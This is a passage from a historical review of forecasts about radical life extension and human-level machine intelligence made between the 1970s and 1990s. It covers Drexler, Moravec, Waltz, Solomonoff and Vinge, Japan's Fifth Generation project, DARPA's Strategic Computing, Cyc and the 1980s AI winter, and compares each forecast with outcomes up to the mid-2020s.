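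| Conventional research substantially lengthens lives | 1986: "may" happen in 10 to 20 years | 1996–2006 | No treatment proven to slow human ageing |
| Early cell-repair machines | 1986: likely "within several decades" | None given | Do not exist |
| Rejuvenation in time for people then aged 30 | 1986: perhaps by the 2040s or 2050s | 2040s–2050s | Date not yet reached |
| Revival of frozen patients | 1986: "three to ten decades", as a guess | 2016–2086 | Has not happened; most of the range remains |
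| Artificial intelligence equal to human abilities | 1986: "beyond firm projection" | None given | Not applicable |

Drexler explained the gap in the last row by writing that programming a machine to equal human abilities would need new science, while building assemblers would take only engineering based on known physical laws. This is close to McCarthy's view that nobody can predict when a missing discovery will be made. It also means that the fastest progress Drexler described had no starting date. His guess for rejuvenation did not depend entirely on that progress, since he also counted on ordinary medicine to keep a 30-year-old alive into the 2040s.

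He was also unusually careful about words, and rejected "immortality" because physical death would remain inevitable, however long people postponed it. He tried to get unbiased opinions from scientists. When he asked Gene Brown, the head of biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, what molecular machines could do, he did not mention medicine. Brown agreed that they should eventually be able to repair and replace damaged proteins, "given sufficient time and effort". His answer supports the idea in principle, but not the dates.

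The first step, designing proteins from scratch, came roughly on time. In 1985 Drexler cited a biotechnology researcher's estimate, then about two years old, that this might happen within 10 to 15 years. In 1997 two Californian scientists had a computer choose the sequence of a small protein, which then folded as they intended. Artificial intelligence has since made protein design far more powerful, but people use it mostly for drugs, enzymes and other chemical purposes, and nobody has used proteins to build an assembler.

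Drexler gave further dates in the 1990s. In a 1993 prediction collected by Elon University, he said that around 2015 devices of molecular size would put the power of a million supercomputers in a pocket. In 1994 he gave two "conservative" estimates for nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule. He said people counting on its benefits should allow 20 years, and people who feared that a competitor would get it first should allow 10. In 2018 the Foresight Institute, which grew out of his ideas, acknowledged that nobody was close to a machine that could build things this way, and wondered whether it would always seem about 20 years away.

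### What became of the forecasters

Campbell had expected that by about 1969 medicine would extend life by up to 30 years. He died of heart disease in 1971, at 61. Leary died of cancer in 1996, at 75. He had arranged for a cryonics company to freeze him but dropped the plan shortly before his death.

Esfandiary died of pancreatic cancer in July 2000, at 69, while finishing a book called *Countdown to Immortality*. He had told people in 1980 that they would probably never die if they survived another 20 years. He died about two months short of that mark, counting from the month Wilson's article appeared. Alcor stores his body in liquid nitrogen. SCENARIO Magazine describes his revival as scheduled for 2030 but dependent on medicine that does not yet exist.

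At 46, Wilson mocked the insurance tables' estimate that people in their forties would die around 2008. He died in January 2007, at 74. Comfort had died in 2000, at 80, and Walford in 2004, at 79.

A few deaths cannot refute a forecast about people in general, since some people would die early even in a world where most lived to 140. But nobody had a treatment that could have saved these men or others their age. Campbell's guess about the critical birth date is harder to settle, because people born in 1949 are now about 77 and many are still alive. The 30-year-old in Drexler's example is now about 70 and, according to the tables of 1986, could expect to live until well into the 2030s.

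## Dates worked out from the growth of computer power, 1975 to 1988

Drexler would not date human-level machine intelligence because he thought it needed new science. Hans Moravec, a graduate student in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford in the mid-1970s, thought it mainly needed faster computers. If he was right, anyone could calculate a date from the price of computing, which had been falling steadily for 25 years. In a collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level machine intelligence made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two and the computer scientist David Waltz made one, and both men extrapolated from computer power. The collectors missed a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, who combined the same method with guesses about how long the theory would take.

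### The formula and how sensitive it is

Hardware extrapolation means dating machine intelligence by projecting when computers will match an estimate of the brain's computing power. The forecaster estimates how many operations a second the brain performs, finds out how many a current machine of a chosen price performs, assumes a rate of growth and reads off the year:

date = start year + doubling time × log₂(required power / current power)

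Suppose a 1988 computer performs a billion operations a second and the brain performs 10 trillion. The gap is 10,000-fold, or 13.3 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 10,000). If computer power doubles every two years, closing the gap takes 26.6 years, which gives a date of about 2015.

If the brain really performs 100 trillion operations per second, the tenfold error adds log₂(10), or 3.3, doublings. At the same rate these take 6.6 years, which moves the date to about 2021. Even a hundredfold error would move it by only 13 years. This tolerance for error is the method's great attraction, since nobody knew the brain's computing power to within a factor of 100. A forecaster who allows ten times as much money for the computer gets a date 6.6 years earlier.

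The assumed doubling time can matter more than either. In the first example, doubling every 18 months instead of every two years would give 2008, and doubling every year would give 2001.

### Moravec's first dates

Moravec worked on computer vision, so he began with the eye. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he treated what the eye sees as an image of a million points, one for each fibre in the optic nerve. Neurons near the retina apply simple operations to this image, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one such operation, so he assumed it applies a thousand of them to each image. At ten images a second, that is 10,000 whole-image operations a second.

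The PDP-10, then the standard computer in artificial intelligence laboratories, took 160 seconds to apply one operation to a picture, which made it 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. Moravec divided this figure by ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture, and estimated that matching human vision would take roughly 100,000 PDP-10s.

Moravec estimated the power of the whole brain by counting neurons. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, the brain can process at most 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10 could process about 10 million at best. The ratio is about 4 million, which Moravec rounded to a million. He admitted that his assumptions were "not unassailable", including that a neuron is a simple switch and that evolution had used neurons efficiently.

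The cost of an electronic component had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. Moravec expected a hundredfold fall over the next five years, because manufacturers were starting to put microprocessors into washing machines, televisions and cars, and mass production had already made radios and calculators cheaper unusually fast. He assumed the usual tenfold fall would follow in the five years after that. In 1976, about $1,000 bought a small computer that he considered only somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost about $1 billion. The combined thousandfold fall would reduce this to about $1 million by 1986.

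He repeated the argument in *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977) and gave dates for intelligence itself in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978). If software kept pace, he wrote, machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years, and 15 years later they would cost about as much as a pocket calculator. Counting from 1978, those dates are 1988 and 2003. The second date depended on the microprocessor boom continuing, because at the usual rate of price decline a $1 million machine would still cost $1,000 after 15 years.

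In the 1978 essay, Moravec also connected thinking machines with immortality. He imagined a surgeon replacing a patient's brain about 100 neurons at a time with programs that did the same job, until the whole mind was running on a computer. People could then store copies of themselves on magnetic tape, which would make personal death "virtually meaningless". This would protect them better than a cure for ageing, because a copy could survive a fatal accident, if one accepts that the copy is the same person. Moravec gave no separate date for the procedure, which would require both a fast computer and a way to measure living neurons well enough to imitate them.

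### Why his 1988 date was later

Moravec's first hardware date had passed by the time he published his book *Mind Children* in 1988. This time he estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. He calculated that the retina processes ten images a second, each with a million points, and that each point takes about a hundred calculations. That comes to a billion calculations a second, roughly the speed of a Cray 2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the 1980s. He estimated that the whole brain was equivalent to 10,000 retinas, or 10 trillion calculations a second, and gave the same figures in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991). He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have this power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

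If power doubles every 18 months, starting with a Cray 2 in 1988, the formula gives 2008. The two dates are also consistent with each other, because cutting the price from $10 million to $1,000 takes another 13.3 doublings, or 20 years at that rate.

Moravec's date for a large machine had therefore moved more than 20 years later, mainly because he had badly underestimated the cost of a brain's worth of computing. His earlier estimate was $1 billion, but by his 1988 figures it would take 10,000 machines like the Cray 2, at more than $10 million each, or over $100 billion. His hopes for the microprocessor boom explain only a little of the change. Without the boom, the $1 billion would have fallen to $1 million in 15 years, giving a date of 1991.

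Part of that increase came from a larger estimate of the brain. A million PDP-10s, each running about a million instructions a second, make 1 trillion instructions a second, and the 1988 figure was ten times higher. The rest came from the price of computing. Moravec recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that researchers in the late 1980s used $10,000 workstations that still ran at only about a million instructions a second. In 1976 he had assumed that $1,000 already bought nearly that much computing power. In 1988 he partly made up for these changes by allowing $10 million for the machine instead of $1 million.

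Moravec later raised his estimate tenfold again, to 100 trillion operations a second. As he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he switched to comparing volumes because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The formula would normally give a later date for the higher estimate, but computing had become cheaper more quickly in the 1990s, and he still expected a $1,000 machine with that power by about 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he expected cheap machines to have enough power slightly sooner, in the 2020s.

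### Waltz's separate dates for speed and memory

David Waltz worked with the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors running side by side. His forecast appeared in the 1988 special issue on artificial intelligence of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He took his estimate of the brain's computing power from another article in the issue, by the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz. Schwartz assumed 100 billion neurons with about 10,000 connections each, and guessed that imitating one neuron would take 10 million elementary operations a second. The whole brain would then need 10¹⁸ (a million trillion) operations a second, 100,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure.

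At a two-year doubling time, a difference of that size moves the date by 33 years. The difference arises mostly because Schwartz estimated the computing power needed to copy every neuron, connection by connection, while Moravec estimated what an efficient program would need to do the same job. Schwartz thought his estimates were uncertain by a factor of about 100, and that a computer might need many orders of magnitude less power if someone discovered what the neurons were computing.

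Waltz assumed a budget of $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the time. That would buy five Connection Machines, which together fell short of the brain's computing power by a factor of 4 million. The US defence research agency was aiming for a thousandfold increase in computing power over ten years, and Waltz assumed that this pace, a doubling every year, would continue into the 2010s. A factor of 4 million is 22 doublings, which counted from 1988 gives 2010, though he wrote 2012. If power had doubled only every two years, the same calculation would have given about 2032.

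Schwartz calculated memory separately. He put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, which would have cost about $20 trillion at the time. Memory had been getting ten times cheaper every five years, so the price would fall to $20 million in 30 years, by 2017. The capacity looks too high even by his own assumptions. His 1,000 trillion connections, at five bytes each, need only an eighth as much memory, which would make the date four or five years earlier.

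Waltz treated 2017 as the earliest date for an intelligent machine, not the date he expected one. He thought hardware would probably be the easiest part, and that understanding the mind and writing the software would take until "well beyond 2017". A finished machine might then need up to 20 years to learn what an adult knows, and researchers would probably have to try more than once.

### Solomonoff's infinity point and Vinge's Singularity

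Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of learning from data, thought the cost of hardware was hardly an obstacle. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain would already cost only about $10 million, and that the price would halve every four years. He gave no figure for the brain's speed.

He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, which could take 1 to 50 years to develop, and most likely 2 to 25. Machines that could improve themselves and read almost any English text would take another five to ten years. A machine with nearly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science would follow "only a few years" later. If "a few" means three, his most likely range runs from 1995 to 2023, and his full range from 1994 to 2048.

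Solomonoff relied on hardware growth for what would happen next. He pictured people buying machines that worked as computer scientists and made computing cheaper, so that the same money bought still more machines. He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending, measured against the cost of enough machines to equal the human community. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, which makes x double every four years while c is 1. When machines have doubled the community, x doubles every two years, and the process keeps speeding up. Together the equations give

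dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Because c is squared, it reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff assumed that the human community was equivalent to 10,000 machines, which would have cost $100 billion in 1985 but $100 million 40 years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives an R of 0.1, and c reaches infinity in about 11 years. By these figures, the process starts in 2025 and ends in 2036.

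He knew that an infinite answer meant the equations would break down before then, and settled for a community 100 times as large as the human one. His weaker assumption was that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues later estimated that the chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep improving chips at the same rate. If further progress gets harder in the same way, a growing community of machines might do little more than keep progress steady.

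In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that his $10 million estimate might be 3 to 10 times too low. With the price halving every four years, it would then reach $10 million 6 to 13 years later. He thought another error roughly cancelled this one. Fewer than 10,000 brains' worth of hardware might be enough, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than separate scientists can.

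Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had described a similar break in the January 1983 issue of Omni magazine. Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* reproduces the page, and Vinge's own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, describes the piece as his first attempt at the subject in print. By "singularity" he meant the point at which people create intelligence greater than their own and can no longer foresee what will follow. He expected this soon but gave no year and made no calculation. He did remark that authors who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world understandable. This suggests a date before about 2083, but it is too vague to count as a dated forecast.

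Vinge first gave years in a 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. By then he also thought it was probably foolish to expect a machine as intelligent as a person before computers were as powerful as a brain.

### How the hardware dates turned out

The table accepts each forecaster's estimate of the brain's capacity and shows when a machine at the stated price reached it. Prices are not adjusted for inflation, which is slightly harsh on the forecasters because the later machines were cheaper in real terms than their prices suggest.

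| Forecast | Requirement | Price | Date given | Real machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | About 1 trillion instructions a second | $1 million | 1986 | About 2002 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion calculations a second | $10 million | Before 2010 | By 2003 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion calculations a second | $1,000 | 2030 | 2020, using graphics chips |
| Waltz, 1988 | 10¹⁸ operations a second | $20 million | 2012 | About 2023, using low-precision arithmetic |
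| Waltz, 1988 | 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes of memory | $20 million | 2017 | Not yet in memory chips; about 2005 on disk |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | One human brain, speed not given | $10,000 | 2025 | Depends on the estimate of the brain |

Moravec's first date was far too early. Even in 1990, by his own later account, supercomputers performed only a billion calculations a second and cost far more than $1 million. Both of his 1988 dates were too late. In 2003 Virginia Tech joined 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine that performed 10 trillion operations a second, for about $5.2 million. In 2020 Microsoft began selling a games console with a graphics chip capable of 12 trillion, for $499. Such a chip reaches that speed only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, but imitating a network of neurons requires that kind of work. In 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card that could perform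 about 100 trillion operations a second, Moravec's later figure, for $1,999.

Waltz was too optimistic about speed because computers did not keep doubling in power every year. In late 2012 the fastest computer in the world, Titan in Tennessee, performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and cost almost $100 million. The first machine to reach 10¹⁸ came in 2022 and cost about $600 million. Those are speeds for high-precision arithmetic, which a simulated neuron probably doesn't need. By 2023 about 500 of Nvidia's specialised chips could perform 10¹⁸ simpler operations a second, and at roughly $30,000 each they cost about $15 million, not counting the rest of the computer. Memory chips became cheaper more slowly than he assumed, and in 2017 his 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes would have cost well over $100 million. But disks could hold that much at an affordable price well before 2017, as he had predicted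 in a footnote.

Solomonoff underestimated the growth of hardware. Between the Cray 2 in 1985 and the 2020 games console, the price of a given amount of arithmetic halved about every 15 months, not every four years as he assumed. He expected a brain's worth of computing to cost $10,000 in 2025, and whether that was too high or too low depends on how much computing a brain does. By Moravec's estimate, it cost a few hundred dollars in 2020. By Schwartz's, it still cost more than $10 million in 2023, over a thousand times Solomonoff's figure.

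### Would the programs follow?

A forecast of when computers will be powerful enough works as a forecast of machine intelligence only if somebody writes a suitable program at about the same time. Moravec had two reasons to expect this. He compared artificial intelligence with early aviation, where inventors with weak engines struggled to build an aeroplane that would fly at all, but strong engines let them get a poor design into the air and improve it. He also thought intelligence was easier to create than people assumed, because it had evolved separately in mammals, birds and octopuses. He described an octopus that studied a lobster in a corked bowl for a long while, then wrapped its arms around the bowl and pulled out the cork. Evolution shows that intelligence is possible, but it took hundreds of millions of years, so it is a poor guide to how long engineers would need.

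Moravec's best evidence came from his own work on getting a vehicle with a television camera to steer around obstacles. The computer took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to see whether a change to the program had helped, so one test could last for hours. Some promising ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, so he could not reasonably try them.

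McCarthy answered the 1976 essay within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence, even on computers a billion times as powerful. He also thought existing computers could probably reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. If he was right on both points, the date could not be predicted from the growth of computer power.

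Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most problems in artificial intelligence. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a test. If Moravec knew how to make a computer process a picture as fully as a person does, he could demonstrate it slowly on the machine he had. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture, and a newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

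This is a good objection to the claim that the methods were already known. It is weaker against Moravec's point about experiments, because someone who has to try hundreds of ideas to find one that works can't spend two days on each picture. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" the millionfold increase.

Other critics thought researchers would not know how to use the computer power. Claude Shannon, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. Schwartz wrote in Daedalus 25 years later that so little was known about the brain's connections that it was hard to rule out any of hundreds of guesses about how to copy them in electronics.

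In the same issue, Waltz argued that faster machines would not fix the standard method of programming by rules, because there is always another exception to add. A programmer can write that birds fly and then make exceptions for penguins and ostriches, but the rule still fails for a bird whose feet are set in cement. He thought an intelligent machine would have to learn most of what it knew from experience. One program, NETtalk, had already learned to pronounce new English words fairly well after repeated training on 4,500 examples. The need for learning partly supports Moravec, since learning takes a great deal of computing, but Waltz thought such methods could produce only parts of an intelligent system.

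Moravec later replied that his critics were thinking of reasoning and had forgotten the senses. In *ripples and puddles*, he allowed that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous" for sensing, because the eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. Anya Hurlbert and Tomaso Poggio, who studied machine vision at MIT, agreed in *Daedalus* that seeing was harder to reproduce than the most sophisticated mathematical reasoning. They thought the field was closer to replacing doctors and lawyers than gardeners and cooks.

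Moravec blamed the field's slow progress on budgets, which he said had shrunk as fast as computing became cheaper between the 1960s and the 1980s. By his account, researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, and for much of that time their computers stayed at about a million instructions a second. In a reply to commentators published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he calculated that giving 1% of the laboratories everyone else's equipment would have made their computers 100 times as powerful, but put them only about seven years ahead.

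Personal computers passed 100 million instructions a second by 1997, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. Perception improved with the machines, as Moravec had predicted. This does not prove that faster computers were the cause, because researchers also developed better methods over the same years, including ways for programs to learn from examples. But many of those methods needed the extra power, which counts against McCarthy's view that the computers of 1976 were enough.

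Moravec gradually allowed more time for the programs. In 1978 he assumed they would be ready when the hardware was. A heading in *Mind Children* gives a forecast of "human equivalence" in 40 years, or by 2028. People sometimes quote this as his date for intelligent machines, but the calculation there is about computing power. Elsewhere in the book he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within 50 years, or by 2038. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article from about 1999, he wrote that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about 20 years after he expected a $1,000 computer to have the necessary power.

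## Programmes of the 1980s that set deadlines for intelligent computers

While Moravec and Waltz were calculating when computers would be powerful enough to think, governments and companies were funding programmes to build intelligent computers by a set date. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, with prototypes due in 1990. The US Department of Defense followed in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a ten-year plan for military machines that could see, understand speech and reason. In 1984 Doug Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, began a ten-year project called Cyc to give a computer common sense. These forecasts are easier to check than most because they came with budgets and milestones.

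### Expert systems and the money they saved

The sponsors' confidence came largely from expert systems, programs that make a specialist's knowledge available to other people. *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl, 1986) describes their two central parts. A knowledge base holds what the expert knows, usually as if-then rules, and an inference engine applies them to a particular case. MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, prompted the doctor for facts such as where the patient's bacteria came from, what shape they were and how they reacted to a stain. It then recommended antibiotics and calculated the doses.

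The best-known commercial example was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could order a DEC computer in a vast number of combinations, and R1 worked out which parts each order needed and how they fitted together. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in use, and the chemical company DuPont had 100, which saved it about $10 million a year, or $100,000 each. R1 therefore saved about 400 times as much as DuPont's average system, and companies that expected savings like R1's were likely to be disappointed.

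In her 1983 paper for Trappl and Vasko, Margaret Boden expected expert systems to "multiply enormously" within ten years, but she also explained why they would stay narrow. Programmers add rules one at a time, and as the rules accumulate, their interactions become too hard to control. Experts also struggle to explain how they work. Eye-movement studies had found that radiologists do not scan X-rays the way they say they do. R1, a large expert system, needed a lot of upkeep. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and DEC's staff were changing roughly half of them every year.

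### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body with government support, published the plan in its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). The new computers would have many processors working in parallel, and would reason from stored knowledge using a programming language based on logic. The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second. An inference is a single step of reasoning, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. Computers of the time could make 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second.

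In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, Gaines offers a commercial explanation for the plan. On this account, chip factories would soon make more chips than professional users could buy, and only consumers could absorb the surplus. Consumers would need computers that understood ordinary speech and writing.

| Target for the 1990 prototypes | Result when research ended in 1992 | Later history |
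|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | Reached the lower figure | Project staff expected 1 billion by about 2000 |
| Translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary, 90% accurate, at 30% or less of the human cost | Not delivered | Common languages, from the late 2010s |
| A typewriter that takes dictation, with a 10,000-word vocabulary | Not delivered | Dictation software, 1997 |
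| Answers to questions in various professions, using 5,000 words and 10,000 rules | Experimental programs in a few fields | Far surpassed in the 2020s |

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for the Fifth Generation project, which took 11 years instead of the planned ten. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives the total cost as about 54 billion yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to $417 million and says that about 100 young engineers took part.

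*Achievements of the FGCS Project*, the project's own assessment, reported that it had established the basic technologies for large-scale parallel knowledge processing. An official quoted by Kahaner said only that it had met its objectives "to a certain extent". Outside reviewers also praised the engineering. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) called the project an outstanding success, though he had followed it sympathetically from the start and admitted that he might be biased. He put its economic impact so far at close to zero, which he thought normal for basic research.

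Bibel also argued that the planners had included a vision for political reasons, and that the public had mistaken it for the project's actual targets. This is only partly fair, because the 1981 report lists translation and dictation under "targets", with vocabulary sizes and a percentage for accuracy. The project dropped much of this and kept the parts that engineers could plan.

Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had shared the project's faith in logic programming, agreed that it had reached its technological goals. But he had hoped to see commercial products on the way by then, and there were none. He blamed this partly on the project's decision to develop applications in an artificial setting rather than among people who needed them. The software was also hard for others to use because most of it needed the project's own special machines. A two-year follow-on project set out to move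 it to ordinary computers.

McCarthy had predicted much of this nine years earlier. In Reason's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he wrote that building the parallel machines was a straightforward engineering task and would probably succeed. He remained doubtful about putting a date on the larger goal, which included common sense. When he visited the project and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one".

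### Strategic Computing and Cyc

Japan's announcement prompted competing spending plans in Europe and the United States. Trappl lists about $300 million for Britain's Alvey programme, which restored money cut after the Lighthill report, and $1.5 billion for a European programme in which "machine intelligence" was the largest of five areas. The US Department of Defense asked for $600 million for the first five years of Strategic Computing, a programme run by its research agency, DARPA. Most of that money was meant for artificial intelligence.

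DARPA planned three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle was supposed to follow roads at first and find its own way across country by the early 1990s. In 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace, and in 1987 it crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at 3 kilometres an hour. DARPA ended the demonstrations soon afterwards. The pilot's assistant worked only in simulators, but the Pacific Fleet tried out part of the naval system.

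In their 2002 book on the programme, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the extra spending at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. They concluded that the programme produced significant technical successes but never achieved machine intelligence, and that DARPA could not get the separate lines of research to fit together. Speech recognition was one of the successes. In the late 1980s a DARPA-funded program at Carnegie Mellon could recognise continuous speech from people it had no recordings of, within a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

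Lenat pointed out a weakness of expert systems: a program that diagnoses skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles, because it lacks the information that cars don't catch diseases. In his Cyc project, he planned to write down the things that everyone knows and encyclopedias leave out. He worked at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium that American companies formed in response to Japan's project. According to Trappl, the consortium had set aside $15 million a year for ten years for artificial intelligence and new computer designs. Cyc received part of this money.

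In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of labour. He hoped that by about 1994 Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. In 1995 he reported that his staff had written about a million statements of common sense in roughly 100 person-years. That was about four times as many entries as he had planned, with less than a third of the labour, though a statement in 1995 may not have been equivalent to a rule in 1986. But Cyc still could not teach itself by reading. When Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited in 1994 with a list of about 100 common-sense questions, it could not answer most of them.

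Lenat regarded the work as a success and continued it at his own company until he died in 2023. By then, large language models had learned a great deal of common sense from text without the handwritten foundation he had thought a machine would need.

### Were these forecasts of human-level machines?

After reading several histories and press coverage from the time, Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful products for narrow tasks, though people often describe the period as a second wave of predictions that machines would soon think like people. In 1982 a writer for Fortune magazine concluded that computer thought would need many more years of work to rise above "the idiot level". The article opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough to "genuine intelligence", but most of it was about how hard even simple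 programs were to build. In 1984 the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but said they had no more claim to intelligence than many ordinary programs.

Muehlhauser also points out that few people in the 1980s published dates for thinking machines. Moravec and the few others who did relied mainly on computer power, not on the success of expert systems. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because people can expect such machines soon without naming a year.

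The book most often blamed for the excitement also fits his view fairly well. Edward Feigenbaum, who had led much of the early work on expert systems at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation* in 1983. Their language was dramatic. The extract printed in the magazine Creative Computing, Feigenbaum and McCorduck's *The fifth generation* (1984), opens with the ancient strategist Sun Tzu on the value of knowledge in war, and a news story by Young (1983) quotes their promise of "computers that reason and inform". But according to McCarthy's review, their main forecast was that building such systems would dominate computing by the 1990s, and their main warning was that the US would fall behind Japan. Neither is a forecast of human-level machine intelligence.

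The Japanese plan is better evidence for the common story. JIPDEC wrote that the computers' intelligence would "approach that of a human being", and Gaines quotes a 1982 version by the committee's chairman, Tohru Moto-oka, in which it would "match" a human being's. The 1981 report also forecast that the 1990s would bring robots with senses and intelligence approaching those of people. That forecast of something close to human-level machine intelligence was wrong. Muehlhauser did not include it in his count because he was counting forecasts by individuals. However, the planners' detailed targets were much more modest than their introduction. They described a computer that answers questions with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which is nowhere near an adult's intelligence.

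Some investors believed human-level programs had arrived. Roger Schank, a Yale researcher who had his own company, described meeting a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system firms. The developer thought an expert system contained everything a person knew and was "just like a person". When Schank told him nobody knew how to build that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

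Muehlhauser is therefore mostly right about what researchers were predicting. The exception is Japan's official plan, whose authors put a decade on near-human robots.

### The 1984 panel and the AI winter

Schank told this story in August 1984, during a discussion at a conference of American artificial intelligence researchers. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years later. Strategic Computing would collapse as "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Japanese government would abandon computing, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rush to rename their projects. Some people were already calling this scenario the "AI Winter".

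The panel is now famous as a warning, but Drew McDermott thought even a milder version of the scenario he described was unlikely, and most of the other speakers were less worried than he was. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would probably grow. When an audience member reminded him that DARPA had sharply cut its speech research in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chance of a repeat at "nil". John McDermott, the developer of R1, argued that disappointed customers would simply become better informed. When someone asked him for successful systems other than R1, he could name several but did not know how much most of them were used or how much money they saved.

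Schank was the most worried. Large companies were setting up artificial intelligence groups with people who had done little more than read a book on the subject. He predicted that when these groups failed to deliver, company presidents would complain to senior defence officials, who would cut the research money. He also admitted that when a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He now thought it might take more than fifty.

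The downturn began in 1987. Many companies had bought expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the language of most American artificial intelligence programs. By then cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same software, and the market for the special machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc., one of the main makers, went bankrupt that year, and its larger rival Symbolics followed in 1993. Several firms that sold tools for building expert systems lost money and dismissed staff.

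DARPA made its cuts in the same period, but not in the way Schank had expected. Jacob Schwartz, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Waltz used, took charge of the agency's computing office in 1987. He regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming and severely cut funding for artificial intelligence.

By 1989, the year in which Drew McDermott had set his worst case, part of it had come true. The self-driving vehicle project had stalled, start-ups were failing and DARPA had cut its funding. But DEC and DuPont still used expert systems daily, and Japan went on to finish the Fifth Generation project and begin another ten-year programme. *Toward Flexible Intelligence* (Otsu, 1993) describes the new programme's aim as "human-like flexible information processing". Even so, in an interview for Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Verge of Making Dreams Come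 True* (2016), Hitoshi Matsubara, the president of Japan's artificial intelligence society, said that the field's second rise had "ended in disappointment".

The renaming McDermott joked about had already begun by the time of the 1984 panel, where a man from one of America's 50 largest companies said his group of four was trying to drop the term "AI" and preferred "knowledge systems" to "expert systems".

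## What happened to the dates for machine intelligence, 1990 to 2026

By 1990 the companies that sold expert systems were in trouble, but chess programs had started to beat grandmasters. Chess forecasts are the easiest to score, because a match has a winner and a date.

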